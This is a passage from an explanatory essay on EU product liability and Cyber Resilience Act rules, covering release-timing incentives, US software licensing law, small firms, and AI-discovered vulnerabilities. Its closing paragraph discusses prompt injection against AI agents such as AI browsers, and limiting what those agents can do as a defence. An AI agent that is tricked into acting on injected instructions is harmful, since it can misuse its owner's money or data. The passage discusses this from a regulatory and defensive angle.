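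National governments have also been slow to act. By June 2026, only Hungary had adopted the necessary law, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government said it would meet the deadline. People in a country that is late may have to wait for their new rights. The EU has no separate liability law for AI because the Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

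### Liability as a way to set the pace

Liability can influence a release date without a regulator choosing one. Let H be the harm that a delay would prevent, s the share of that harm the maker expects to pay for, and D what the delay would cost the maker. The maker gains by waiting if

s × H > D.

Suppose a company is about to sell heating controllers to 200,000 homes, and a flaw would let attackers turn off the heating in winter. The company expects burst pipes to flood one home in 1,000, at €10,000 each, so the expected harm, H, is €2 million. Repairing the flaw first would take a month and cost the company €500,000 in lost business. Waiting makes financial sense only if the company expects to pay for more than a quarter of the flood damage. Rules on evidence can therefore change the release date by raising the share of victims who win in court.

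Liability also corrects part of the imbalance Anderson described, but it could make companies too cautious. Suppose the heating company's €500,000 is 2 per cent of the value lost through the delay, in line with the estimate Andreessen cited. Waiting would then cost society €25 million and prevent €2 million of harm. A company that had to pay for all the harm would still wait, because €2 million is more than the €500,000 it would lose by waiting.

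The objection is correct in principle, but the 2 per cent is an average for innovation across an economy, and it probably overstates the loss from a month's delay here. Most households would keep their old thermostat or buy a rival's controller, and lose very little. The objection is stronger for a product with no good substitute, such as the first program to detect a dangerous disease.

The Act's sales ban will apply to every company selling in the EU, so a careful maker should not lose European customers to a careless one. This addresses another argument for speed, that rivals will not wait. But a company could launch first in the United States, and Europeans would then get the product later.

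### The American approach

American law leaves more of these losses with users. Software licences there commonly disclaim responsibility for faults or limit compensation to the price of the software, and courts often enforce these terms. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a construction company had used a program that made its bid about $1.95 million too low. The program's maker already knew of the bug and had sent a newer version to some other customers. Washington's Supreme Court held that the licence limited the construction company to recovering the licence fee.

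Courts are much less willing to enforce these terms when a consumer is physically injured, and some products, such as medical devices, have binding security rules. For most software, the federal government has relied on persuasion. In May 2024 the cybersecurity agency CISA launched its "Secure by Design" pledge, in which companies promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication. The pledge was voluntary and had no penalty for failure. The first signatories' year ended in May 2025, a month after two of the officials who had led the work left the agency.

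### Small firms and open-source developers

Smaller companies complain about the paperwork. A firm with three employees has to document its risks much as a large one does, but with fewer people. The Commission's guidance includes 67 worked examples written with such firms in mind, and Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* mentions training, EU funding and possibly simpler forms.

They have a better case about the timetable. A door lock's maker must follow official standards to assess it without an outside examiner, and Mondaq reports that these standards are not yet available. Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme*, an article promoting a Czech industry conference, reports that a European standards body had finished 17 final drafts by August but that public consultation on some of them would run into November. It asks whether the EU will have to postpone the 2027 date. Legal 500's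 *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems partly because standards were late. If the standards arrive only shortly before December 2027, a short delay for the products that need them would be fairer than making small firms compete for a limited number of examiners.

Open-source volunteers are mostly exempt, and foundations that support commercially used projects will have lighter duties. Companies that build volunteers' code into their products must check it and send back any fixes they make. This should help projects such as PHP, but it may bring more reports to maintainers who, like curl's Daniel Stenberg, already have too many to read.

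### When a maker knows of thousands of flaws

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is easy to follow when a company learns of one flaw a week, but much harder when AI tools report hundreds. The Act does not define "known", so it is unclear whether a flaw counts as known when it is reported or only after somebody has checked the report.

Suppose a company's tools find exploitable flaws at random, at an average rate of λ a week, and each takes T weeks to repair. On an average day, λ × T of them are known but unrepaired. The chance that there are none is

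e^(−λT).

With two new flaws a week and a week to repair each, the company has a 14 per cent chance of being free to launch on any given day. Cutting the repair time to two days raises the chance to 56 per cent. With 20 new flaws a week and a week to repair each, the chance is about one in 500 million.

The company could get around this by stopping the search, repairing everything on its list and launching before it looks again. Sorena reports that the ban applies only when the product goes on the market, so this might be legal. But the rule would then reward the company for not looking. The Act partly guards against this by requiring effective and regular tests, and the company would have to repair whatever it found after launch. Regulators could also specify how thorough the search must be and how close to launch it must happen. The reporting duty is much less affected, because it covers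 only flaws that attackers have used. If VulnCheck's estimate of 1.4 per cent applied, a company with 1,000 flaws would have to report about 14.

AI could also weaken a defence in the Product Liability Directive, which usually lets a maker avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. As AI tools make flaws easier to find, fewer makers will be able to argue this convincingly.

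Prompt injection is the hardest case for the Act because every maker of an AI agent knows about the weakness before launch and cannot fully fix it. Read literally, the ban could keep agents such as AI browsers off the European market. A maker might still comply by using ordinary code to limit what the agent can do, then showing in its risk assessment that an attacker who tricks the model gains nothing useful. This would probably work for an agent that can only summarise public web pages, but not for one that can send its owner's money to a stranger.
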